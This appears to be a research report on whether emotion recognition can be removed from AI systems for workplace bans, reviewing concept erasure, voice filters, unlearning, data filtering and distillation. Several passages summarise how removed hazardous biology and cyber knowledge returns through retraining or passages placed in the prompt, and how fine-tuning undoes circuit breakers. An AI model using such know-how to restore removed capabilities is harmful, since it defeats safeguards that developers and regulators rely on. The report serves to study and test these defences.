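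Peña and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove all the emotional information and that privacy is "not fully granted, but clearly improved". They suggest that an accuracy below 60% may be too low for anyone to exploit. This is optimistic for a workplace, where a camera takes thousands of pictures of an employee in a day. If the system's mistakes vary from one picture to the next, the average of its guesses will be more reliable than any single guess. A supervisor may also accept a rough score.

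Their last experiment, on attractiveness, used ordinary photographs of celebrities. They trained a classifier to predict which people others had labelled attractive, and biased the training data so that 70% of the attractive people were smiling and 30% of the others were. With the original representations, the classifier recognised 84.2% of attractive people who smiled and 66.7% of those who didn't, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. SensitiveNets reduced the gap to 8.3 points, compared with 2.1 when the training data was unbiased. The blinded representations therefore still contained enough information about smiles for the classifier to learn some of the bias.

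Researchers had found the same problem in text earlier. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained a model to hide the race, gender or age of people who wrote tweets. By the end of training, the adversary inside the system could predict these attributes no better than chance. But a new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered some of the hidden information. So information may remain in the representations even when the adversary can no longer detect it.

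### Erasing emotion with a formula

Linear concept erasure replaces this contest with a calculation that edits the representations of a finished model, so the developer does not have to retrain anything. The best-known version, *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), protects against linear probes, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a prediction.

Call the representation X and the label Z, with Z equal to 1 for an angry clip and 0 for a calm one. The condition for erasure is that every feature has zero covariance with the label:

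Cov(X, Z) = 0

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Belrose and colleagues prove that the features have zero covariance with the emotion label exactly when the angry clips and the calm clips have the same average representation, so any weighted sum of the features also has the same average in both groups. Under the standard ways of training and scoring probes, a linear probe can then do no better than one that ignores the clip and always gives the same probability.

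To meet the condition, LEACE replaces each representation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

where E[X] is the average representation. The matrix W rescales and recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. P keeps only the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the effect of W. The formula then subtracts the result from x. Of all the linear edits that satisfy the condition, this one changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance.

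Suppose a voice system describes each clip by just two features, pitch and loudness, measured relative to the speaker's usual level. With four invented clips, LEACE does this:

| Clip | Label | Pitch and loudness before | Pitch and loudness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Angry | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | Angry | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| C | Calm | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| D | Calm | −3, −1 | −1, −1 |

Before erasure, pitch averages 2 for angry clips and −2 for calm ones, while loudness averages 0 for both. The covariance with the label is therefore 1 for pitch and 0 for loudness. Pitch and loudness also covary with each other, and W adjusts for this. The formula subtracts (pitch − loudness) from the pitch and leaves the loudness unchanged. Afterwards, pitch and loudness both average 0 in each group. In this example, each angry clip also becomes identical to a calm one, so no probe of any kind could separate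 them.

LEACE kept the part of the pitch that varies with loudness, because that part contains no information about anger. Setting the pitch to zero would also have erased the label, but with an average squared change of 5 instead of 4.

Now suppose that people show anger in two ways. In hot anger they speak loudly and fast, and in cold anger quietly and slowly. Calm people are loud and slow, or quiet and fast. With 1 for above average and −1 for below, the clips are:

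- Angry: loudness 1 and speed 1, or loudness −1 and speed −1.
- Calm: loudness 1 and speed −1, or loudness −1 and speed 1.

The average loudness and speed are 0 in both groups, so neither feature covaries with the label, and LEACE leaves the clips unchanged. But loudness multiplied by speed is 1 for every angry clip and −1 for every calm one, so a probe that uses this product is always right. A small neural network can easily learn such a rule.

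A linear rule could still get three of these four clips right by calling only the loud, fast clip angry. This does not contradict the theorem, because the guarantee concerns the loss, the quantity that a probe minimises in training, rather than the number of clips classified correctly. A linear probe trained in the usual way on these clips would give each a 50% chance of being angry.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the representations that four general-purpose vision models produced from celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, treating one as the system's task and the other as the one to erase. They used AUROC to measure how much information about the erased attribute survived. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random face with the attribute above a random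 face without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, while new neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. LEACE therefore removed almost all the information linear probes could use, but the neural networks could still easily recover the attributes. These attributes are mostly not emotions, but they include smiling, one of the main signals an emotion classifier uses, and there is no obvious reason emotion labels would be harder to recover.

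He and colleagues also found a problem that better software cannot fix. They prove that when the system's lawful task is associated with the attribute the developer wants to erase, an edit that erases the attribute across the whole population must either destroy the information a linear program needs for the task or leave the attribute detectable by linear means among people who are alike on the task.

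The EU ban allows software to detect a smile at work but not to infer happiness. Because smiling people are happy more often than others, a developer who erases happiness from a camera's representations will damage a simple smile detector, or leave a probe able to pick out the happier people among those smiling.

The researchers used 19,237 chest X-rays to measure how much erasing information harms a diagnostic task. The task was to find collapsed lungs, and the information to be erased was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE erased the tube information, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. With a variant that erases it separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, the AUROC was 0.865. But with either version, a probe given the diagnosis could still detect the tube, with an AUROC of about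 0.77. In the workplace, a supervisor who knows a great deal about a call is in a similar position to that probe.

In an extreme case, a supervisor's other knowledge can expose emotions that the released data hides completely. Suppose customers complain after half of all calls, and agents are angry in half of all calls, independently of the complaints. A vendor releases one number per call, which is 1 if exactly one of these happened and 0 otherwise. Nobody can infer the agent's mood from the number alone, so even a perfect test of the released data would find no leak, but a supervisor with the complaints log can tell for every call whether the agent was angry.

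Other linear methods have these limits too. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, from 2022, as an adversarial game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a linear transformation trained to prevent this. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task, but He and colleagues show that it faces the same conflict when the task and the attribute are associated.

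For anyone worried about nonlinear probes, they recommend either nonlinear erasure or controls outside the representation, such as access restrictions and data use agreements, which are rules on use.

### Cleaning the recording

A developer could also remove the emotion before the recording reaches the model. Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019), in *Emotionless*, did this for voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which send their users' speech to a company's servers. They wanted the company to receive the words without the mood, so they converted emotional speech into neutral speech in three steps:

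1. A program called WORLD describes the recording, at intervals of 5 milliseconds, by its pitch, by the distribution of its energy across frequencies, and by how much of the sound is noise.
2. A neural network converts the features of happy or angry speech into those of neutral speech.
3. WORLD turns the converted features back into sound.

The network in the second step is a CycleGAN. It contains two generators, one that turns emotional speech into neutral speech and one that does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell the generators' output from real recordings. Training minimises

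Loss = Loss_adv + λ · Loss_cyc

The first term is low when the discriminators cannot recognise the output as artificial. The second, weighted by λ, is low when converting a clip to the other style and back returns the original. It keeps the generator from replacing the speech with an unrelated neutral sentence, but it may also weaken privacy. A network can restore an angry clip more accurately if the neutral version still contains traces of how angry the original was, so training may lead the network to keep those traces.

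Aloufi and colleagues used RAVDESS, a set of 1,440 recordings in which 24 professional actors speak two sentences in a North American accent. They tested only happy and angry speech, on about 40 recordings kept out of training. The accuracy of an emotion classifier fell by about 96%, and speaker-recognition software worked almost as well as before. But Google's speech recognition had an average word error rate of 35%, or roughly one mistake for every three words. The actors spoke only two sentences, so a real conversation might have produced more errors. A call centre could hardly use such transcripts to settle a dispute with a customer.

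The emotion result also comes from an easy test, because the classifier was built for the original recordings. Aloufi and colleagues report no test with a classifier trained on converted speech. An employer who knew about the filter could run labelled recordings through it and train a classifier on the output. Similar training has worked on photographs. Peña and colleagues describe earlier methods that altered pictures of faces to hide the person's gender. Those methods distorted the information without eliminating it, and classifiers trained on the altered pictures could easily detect gender.

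Research since 2019 has not closed this gap. In *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary phone app to change the pitch and tempo of acted recordings. They tested the results on a neural network that had reached 97% accuracy in testing and on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. They conclude that both "consistently failed" to infer the right emotion, but their tables support this more clearly for GPT-4o than for the neural network. The tables list 36 altered clips for each of two actors, spread evenly over six emotions. For each actor, GPT-4o identified 6 clips correctly, about as many as guessing would, and the neural network identified 10.

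They too do not report training a classifier on edited speech, and they leave to future work whether signal processing could reverse the edits. It probably could in many cases, because raising the pitch by a known amount is as easy to undo as to do. Other researchers have used more elaborate tools. DARE-GP, a system that Soumik and colleagues describe, uses genetic programming to protect people from emotion recognition in smart speakers.

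Editing the sound also tends to change the emotion label rather than suppress it. When Soumik and colleagues sped up one actress's neutral speech, both models often labelled it as fear. If a call-centre agent used such an app, her employer's software might report that she was frightened throughout an ordinary shift. Her real mood would stay private, but the software would still attribute emotions to her.

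Much recent work on voice privacy has the opposite goal. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to hide who was speaking while preserving the words and the emotion. The organisers note that people generally consider this compatible with the GDPR as long as nobody can link the emotion to the individual or learn sensitive health information from it. That condition rarely holds at work, where the company's records show which agent took each call.

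This research nevertheless suggests a better way to remove emotion, because some anonymisation systems lose it by accident. *StreamVoiceAnon+* (Kuzmin, Lee and Chng, 2026) explains that these systems convert speech into tokens that represent its content but not its emotion. They then generate a new voice from the tokens, and this voice tends to use the most common acoustic patterns. With one such system, an emotion recogniser correctly labelled an average of only 39.7% of the clips of each emotion. Kuzmin and colleagues treated this as a defect and raised the average to 49.2%, with a word error rate of 5.77%. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise aims to stop live anonymisation systems from losing emotion.

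A developer who wanted to protect workers could instead try to remove emotion completely. The low word error rate suggests that converted speech no longer has to be hard to understand, although that figure comes from a system designed to keep emotion, on a different test from the one Aloufi and colleagues used. Removing emotion may also make speakers harder to identify. *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) finds that programs for recognising emotions and programs for recognising speakers rely on overlapping features of speech, so the filter might lock out some callers at a company that verifies them by voice.

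Deleting the audio after transcribing it would be more thorough because it would remove the tone of voice entirely, although a language model could still infer a mood from the words. Aloufi and colleagues anticipated this and proposed filtering the content of the speech as well.

All these filters protect people only from whoever receives the filtered version. Aloufi and colleagues placed theirs between the user and the company that runs the voice assistant, so the user controls the original. In a call centre, the employer usually owns the headsets and stores the calls, so it can analyse the original recordings with any software unless the filter runs before they reach it. An emotion-blind door camera has the same weakness if the employer keeps the video.

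### Forgetting a label or a speaker

Some "machine unlearning" research that appears to remove emotion recognition leaves the ability in place. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to stop a face classifier from recognising fear. They used RAF-DB, a collection of 15,339 face images labelled as surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness, anger or neutral. After unlearning, the share of fearful faces it recognised in the test set fell from 56.76% to zero, while its accuracy on the other six labels barely changed, from 85.1% to 84.9%.

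Their method inserts a small matrix U between the part of the network that extracts features, g, and the part that chooses a label, h:

before: h(g(x))

after: h(UUᵀg(x))

The researchers choose U to preserve as much of the variation among the other faces, and as little of the variation among fearful ones, as possible. Here U reduced the features to six dimensions.

By its own standard, this is a complete success, since the result matches that of a classifier trained from scratch without any fearful faces. But the software still recognises emotions. It gives a fearful worker another label, perhaps surprise or sadness, and recognises anger and happiness about as well as before. The original network is also unchanged, which Fang and colleagues count as a practical advantage, but anyone with the whole model can remove the matrix and immediately restore its ability to recognise fear.

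Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025), in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, instead tried to remove the influence of particular recordings from an emotion recogniser while keeping it useful for everyone else. A company needs to do this when a person whose voice helped to train the model asks it to delete her recordings, as she may. Their method was meant to work without access to the rest of the training data.

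In their main tests, the researchers fine-tuned a model on acted or otherwise emotional Italian speech from a collection with 68 speakers and seven emotions, then made it forget between 10 and 100 recordings from one or two of those speakers. With one version of the method and 30 recordings to forget, average recall on those recordings fell from 1.000 to 0.036. As intended, the model could still read most people's emotions, and its average recall on speakers it had never heard fell only from 0.902 to 0.844.

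The method doesn't protect even the speaker who asked for deletion in the way she might expect. For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained a model without the 30 recordings. Its recall on them was still 0.964, because it had learned to recognise emotion from the remaining data. Deleting a worker's recordings from the training set therefore doesn't stop the model from recognising her emotions. The unlearned model does worse on the 30 recordings than guessing, which would give 0.143, because its training pushed it towards wrong answers on them, but that training was not designed to make it fail on her next call.

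### Testing whether the emotion has gone

In a fair test of removal, the tester trains new probes on the altered representations or recordings after the developer has finished, and reports the most successful one. The tester should use several kinds of probe, all at least as powerful as the software an employer could buy. Inspecting the data by eye can't replace this test. Peña and colleagues plotted their blinded representations in two dimensions and saw no separation between emotions, even though a neural network could still identify the expression in most of the photographs.

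The tester also needs data from people the developer has not used. An edit such as LEACE estimates averages and covariances from a sample, so it fits that sample better than it fits new data. The error grows with the number of features and shrinks with the size of the sample. In the X-ray study, which used 768 features, one group had only about 100 patients with a tube, and the edit specific to that group worked only approximately on new patients. An edit fitted to CFEE, which has 230 people, could have a similar problem. He and colleagues therefore used separate groups of people to fit the edit, train the probes and measure the result.

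An employer would usually know more than the representation contains, so the tester should give the probes the same knowledge. For a call centre, this might include the agent's name, the length of the call and whether the customer complained. The tester should then measure how well the probes can distinguish moods among otherwise similar calls. In the X-ray study, the representation still revealed a good deal about the tube within each diagnosis after LEACE, but a test without this step made it look as if the representation added nothing. The best probe that saw only the representation detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

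A successful probe proves that the information is there, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because a better probe might succeed. This matters most for methods without a mathematical guarantee, including SensitiveNets and the voice filters, where the only evidence for removal is failed probes.

Information about other emotions can remain after a developer removes a few labels, so a tester should also check for valence, arousal and some emotions that the developer did not train against. CFEE contains fearful faces, but Peña and colleagues did not include fear among their six expressions or test for boredom or frustration. The smile experiment comes closest to such a test, and some of the information remained.

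The biggest gap is in the evidence on natural behaviour. Peña and colleagues used emotional faces posed in a laboratory, with controlled lighting and easily recognisable expressions. Aloufi and colleagues used professional actors, as did Soumik and colleagues for much of their material. These studies also relied mainly on categories from basic emotion theory, whose links to what people feel are disputed. They mostly test whether a method can hide acted emotions, such as anger, from a classifier trained on acted emotions.

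An irritated agent who is trying to stay polite may tighten her voice slightly or pause before answering. A filter that has learned to flatten an actor's shouting might leave those signs untouched, or they may be so faint that it removes them easily. Posed recordings cannot show which is true. Signs of anger also vary by culture, so a filter that removes them in North American actors may miss those that a classifier could learn from people elsewhere.

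A better test would use recordings of real calls from several countries, with both annotators' labels and the agents' own reports of how they felt. The labels would show whether software could still produce judgments that a supervisor might act on, and the reports would show whether it could still detect how the agents felt. However, the agents, whom the bans protect, would have to tell researchers how they felt during calls their employer had recorded.

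## Removing emotion recognition from general-purpose models

A general-purpose model learns to recognise emotions along with everything else it learns from text, pictures and sound, so unlike a specialist system, it has no separate emotion classifier to delete. To remove the skill, a developer has to retrain the model or build the next one differently.

### How well current models recognise emotions

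Emotion-recognition scores depend heavily on the test. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 video clips with questions about emotion, sentiment and intent. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3%, and the average was 29.4%. In *EmoS* (2026), Gemini-3 reached 61.1% without special training. The two tests use different clips and labels, so the difference between these scores does not show how much models have improved. Poor recordings still cause errors. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on clips with degraded or missing faces and sound. The best, gemini-3.1-flash, scored 46.6 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly reported emotions.

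These figures look low partly because of what counts as the right answer. In MME-Emotion, the right answer is the clip's label in an existing public dataset. In DFEW, a collection of short videos of faces, it is the emotion that most of ten annotators chose. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL on 11,697 of these videos, with seven emotions to choose from. Its answer matched the majority's on 58.1% of the videos and at least one annotator's on another 21.9%. After further training on DFEW, the figures were 75.4% and 15.7%, so its answer matched at least one annotator's on 91% of the videos.

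Among the untrained model's wrong answers on videos that divided the annotators, 62% matched a minority vote. Some of these matches are luck, since 43% still matched when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among similar videos. The difference suggests that the model often responds to what the dissenting annotators saw.

The annotators did not know what the people in the videos felt. Another benchmark, EmoNet-Face-HQ, uses 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which show no real person's feelings. The main exception is research on signals such as heart activity and brain waves. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in this area often rely on what participants say they felt or on the material they showed participants. Most benchmarks for faces and voices therefore measure how well a model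 predicts an observer's label, which is the skill a developer would have to remove.

The way researchers question general-purpose models can hide the models' skill at recognizing emotions. The EmoNet-Face-HQ paper concluded that these models did little better than guessing on average. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) used the same portraits and the same ratings by four psychology experts. They asked about one emotion at a time and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes", instead of requesting a written list of emotions.

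On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, the new method raised the average agreement between eleven open models and an individual expert from 0.425 to 0.553, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was only 0.468. On real photographs of posed expressions, the method raised accuracy by only three percentage points on average, and two models did worse.

Testing with only one prompt can wrongly suggest that emotion recognition has been removed from a model. Google's unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 when the prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 with a different prompt.

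### Unlearning, filtering and distillation

Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer prepares a "forget set", in this case faces and voices with emotion labels, and a "retain set" of tasks the model should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three methods. The simplest, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

Loss = L_retain − L_forget

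Each L is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability, so the minus sign trains the model to get the forget set wrong. Maximising entropy instead trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over the possible outputs for the forget set. Representation misdirection pushes the model's representations of the forget set in a random direction and is designed to leave its representations of other data unchanged.

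The choice of method matters because a wrong emotion label can also harm a worker. Gradient difference might produce a model that confidently calls an angry worker happy. Maximising entropy comes closer to what the bans require, but a model that spreads its probabilities evenly across labels may still output one if told to.

Unlearning needs only a fairly short period of further training, and Lee and colleagues had to label less than 0.01% as much data as they had used to train the original model.

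Filtering removes documents from the training data before a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that knew little about biological threats. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this check. A small classifier could then examine the rest and put back harmless biology, or the researchers could discard everything the search had caught. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. Because it requires training a new model, it suits a company's next model better than its current one.

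In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first made the teacher unlearn an ability, then trained a student that started with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. The student copies the teacher's behaviour but not whatever remains of the ability in the teacher's weights.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

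θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ is the model's weights, N is random noise and β is the strength of the noise. The developer chooses α, which runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original weights). More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair required more computing. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could add an unlearning step at little extra cost.

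### How long removal lasts

Lee and colleagues show that a model can behave as if it lacks an ability that is still in its weights. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they next trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started with random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

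These models were tiny, with about 100 million weights in the language experiment. Lee and colleagues also tried a partial version of distillation on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion, to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. This again slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. They suspect they used too little data for the distillation.

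*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence on durability at a larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained several text-only models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of a biology test that measured how much probability they gave to each answer without showing them the alternatives. They scored below the unfiltered model on a multiple-choice version, but about the same on general knowledge and common sense.

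The filtered models also resisted retraining through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the biology collection and test they used had cost its creators more than $200,000.

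But the filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology if the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking, further training that scrambles the model's representations of dangerous material, made this harder. No combination of defences worked when the model was both retrained and given such passages.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, investigated why unlearned knowledge comes back. They used networks with only two layers, small enough for them to see in the weights how the network stored each logical rule it had learned. They made each network unlearn a rule and then trained it again for up to 60 passes through the data. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the rule wrong. The task vector method measures how the weights change as the network learns the rule better,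 then moves them the opposite way. The table shows how often the network regained the rule:

| Unlearning method | After training on the removed rule | After training on all the rules | After training only on other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent and the task vector method left the original encoding of the rule almost intact. Later training tended to move the weights back towards their original values, even when the training data did not include the removed rule. The distilled networks had a different encoding and relearned the rule only when the researchers taught it to them directly.

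Large models may not behave like these toy networks, but O'Brien and colleagues found something similar. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. If emotion recognition behaves the same way, a call centre that trains an unlearned model on old transcripts to improve the model's answers to customers could accidentally restore its ability to read agents' moods.

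### Image generators and indirect descriptions

Researchers have also tried to erase concepts from models that generate images. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including everyday objects, celebrities, artistic styles and company logos. Most earlier tests had asked for an erased concept by name. *EMMA* also described the concept without naming it, for example by asking for a loyal companion with a wagging tail instead of a dog.

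When prompts named an object, MACE did best, keeping the object out of 98.6% of images. With long descriptions, this fell to 70.5%. The unaltered generator also left out the described object 23.2% of the time. MACE therefore greatly reduced the object's appearances, from about 77% of images to about 30%, but did not eliminate them.

Erasing one object also made the generator worse at drawing similar ones. For example, when the methods erased bicycles, they often damaged its ability to draw motorbikes. After MACE erased an object, the generator successfully drew unrelated objects 91.6% of the time but similar ones only 79.4% of the time, down from about 94% for both. A developer who erases anger probably wants to weaken frustration too, so some of this spillover would be welcome. But she might also damage the model's ability to describe someone who is concentrating.

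*EMMA* tests the erasure of concepts from image generators, which turn words into pictures, whereas a supervisor wants a model to describe a picture or a recording. A model that cannot draw an angry face might still recognise one, as many people can. None of the erased concepts was an emotion, either. *EMMA* is therefore more useful as a guide to testing than as a forecast of whether emotion recognition can be removed. A developer who thinks she has removed anger should also ask the model indirect questions, such as whether an agent seems about to lose her temper.

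Erasure methods generally assume that a model stores different concepts at least partly separately, according to *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025). The paper reports that one method struggled with abstract or entangled concepts such as "freedom". Anger is probably such a concept too, which is another reason to expect that emotion will be difficult to erase.

### Whether the results carry over to emotion

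None of these studies permanently removes emotion recognition from a general-purpose model. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, temporarily switching off parts of it in three open models that accept text, images and sound. For each of five emotion labels, including neutral, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons (internal units) in the relevant part of the model that responded most selectively to that label.

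Switching off the neurons linked to one emotion reduced the average recognition of that emotion in faces from 60.5% to 34.7% in Google's Gemma-4-12B, where guessing would give 20%. In the other two models, it fell by about 10 percentage points. Switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. Recognition of the other emotions rose slightly on average, so a model without its anger neurons can still recognise fear.

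Neurons that Zhao and colleagues identified using faces also affected recognition of the same emotion in voices, and those identified using voices affected recognition in faces. A developer might therefore be able to remove both abilities at once. But Zhao and colleagues did not test whether these neurons also help the models understand emotion in writing. If they do, removing them would damage that ability too.

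The biology results may not transfer to emotion. Detailed knowledge of how a virus spreads comes from a small set of technical documents with distinctive vocabulary, whereas emotion appears throughout fiction, dialogue, photographs and recorded speech. Filtering by keyword would remove many novels and still miss passages that convey fear without naming it, like the stories Anthropic used to find its emotion vectors.

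O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic and harmful material were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Emotion recognition is neither a set of facts nor a tendency, but models can learn it, like toxicity, from a huge variety of sources, so filtering will probably work less well for it than it did for biology.

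Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that a broad skill can be removed. Korean made up half of their model's training data, and distillation still removed it durably. However, Korean is easy to separate from English because it has its own script and vocabulary. Multiplication is a closer comparison to emotion recognition because it overlaps with addition, which the researchers wanted to keep. There the result depended on the unlearning method. Maximising entropy reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3% and kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction. With representation misdirection, the figures were 6.8% and 62%. Emotion recognition overlaps with far more of a general-purpose model's skills than multiplication does.

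### Rebuilding the inference from its parts

A developer could aim for narrow or broad removal. Narrow removal, which fits the EU ban, would stop the model from inferring emotions from images and voices but leave its understanding of emotion in text intact. Broad removal, which might do more to enforce the Californian ban, would eliminate the model's emotion concepts, so it could not infer a mood from a chat message either.

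Narrow removal may take less retraining than the biology work suggests. Wu and colleagues explain that developers have built many of these models by adding image and sound components to an existing language model. A developer could keep the language model, filter emotion labels out of the captions and audio descriptions, and repeat only the training on images and sound. For example, she could replace the caption "an angry man" with "a man with lowered brows and pressed lips".

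The resulting model could still describe a face and would have learned from text what lowered brows often mean. Both abilities are lawful and useful, but together they are enough to guess that a worker is angry, even if the model was never trained on a photograph labeled "angry". Similarly, anyone who can add can multiply slowly by adding repeatedly. A capable model might combine the two abilities without being told to when someone asks how the worker is feeling.

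The developer could train the model not to both describe the agent and interpret that description, but an employer could then use one model to describe and another to interpret. The EU ban would probably still apply to this arrangement, but removing the ability from the first model would not prevent it, and neither model alone would do anything forbidden.

This argument is limited because a description carries less information than the recording. "She spoke loudly and paused twice" leaves out most of what an annotator hears in a voice. Current models rely a good deal on sound. In *Face Is Not All You Need*, removing the sound from clips with degraded faces cut gemini-3.1-flash's score from 49.8 to 37.3. Narrow removal might therefore protect an agent whose irritation shows only in a slight change of tone, but do little for one who shouts.

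Broad removal would block this route if it worked, because the model could no longer infer emotion from a frown. But the developer would have to filter or unlearn far more, which would do more damage to lawful uses. An employer might also be able to put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use biology missing from their training when it was supplied in the prompt, and a few pages on how anger looks and sounds are much easier to find than advanced virology.

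### An experiment that would test removal

Researchers could test this with an open model of about 10 billion parameters that accepts images, sound and text. They would compare the original with a version trained only to refuse questions about emotion, a version put through unlearning, and a student model distilled from that unlearned version. They would also build a version whose image and sound training data had no emotion labels. All the altered versions would aim at narrow removal. Broad removal by filtering would require training a language model from scratch, so they might first try it at a smaller scale.

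*Target.* The researchers would try to remove the model's ability to predict which emotion labels annotators give to faces and voices, using anger, happiness, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise for the removal. They would then measure how often the model gives the right label and how often it gives any emotion label at all. They would word the prompts in many ways, some of them indirect, and record answer probabilities as well as written answers. They would also train new probes on the model's representations, as in a fair test of a face or voice system.

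*Held-out labels.* The researchers would then test whether the model could recognize emotions they had not trained against, such as frustration, boredom and embarrassment, judge students' attention, and rate how positive someone seems from 0 to 10. If the scores stayed high, the training would have removed little more than the model's use of six emotion words. The clips should come from people who did not appear in the removal data and should include natural conversations in several languages.

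*Retained tasks and side effects.* The model should still detect smiles and raised voices, transcribe speech, describe photographs, and explain why a character in a story is upset. The researchers would also test the model's general knowledge and check whether it had become harsher or slower to notice a user in danger. They should report results separately by sex and ethnicity, because *EMMA* found that some erasure methods increased an image generator's bias towards men and white people.

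*Reassembly.* Each altered model would describe the test clips without naming emotions, and an unaltered language model would guess the emotion labels from the descriptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the language model is right 45% of the time, when chance would give 17%. An employer could then get at least 45% accuracy the same way, however thoroughly the developer had removed the altered model's direct ability to recognize emotions. The developer could lower that figure only by making the descriptions worse.

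Finally, the researchers would retrain every version with the same amount of computing and the same number of labelled clips. A realistic maximum would be about 9,400 clips, roughly the number Pandey and colleagues used in each training run when they raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 58% to 75%. The researchers would also do a separate run on unrelated material, such as customer service transcripts, to see whether emotion recognition returns by accident.

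The most important comparison is with the version that never saw emotion labels for faces or voices. The biology and language studies judged removal against a model that had never learned the material, and that model learned it slowly. Emotion recognition may be faster to learn, because a model that can already describe faces in detail might need only a few hundred labelled examples to match emotion words to them, and researchers have published many thousands. If so, even perfect removal would not last in a model that customers can retrain.

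## What lawful and protective uses removal would cost

If a customer can restore emotion recognition by retraining a model, removal mainly affects people who don't try to restore it. An employer determined to score its agents' moods could pay someone to do the retraining, but a blind person who uses the same model through a phone app probably could not. Whether removal is worth the loss to lawful users depends on what they do with emotion recognition and how well it works for them.

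### Whose emotion, where and why

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission separates lawful uses from banned ones by person, place and purpose. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy, but it may use them to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, if it doesn't track employees and has sufficient safeguards. As with the school's language app and the trainee actors' role-play, whether a use is lawful depends on the setting, which a model cannot reliably infer from a face or a voice.

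The ban can cover well-intentioned uses. It applies to software that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls, although the Commission accepts that such software is usually meant to prevent conflict and make colleagues more aware of each other.

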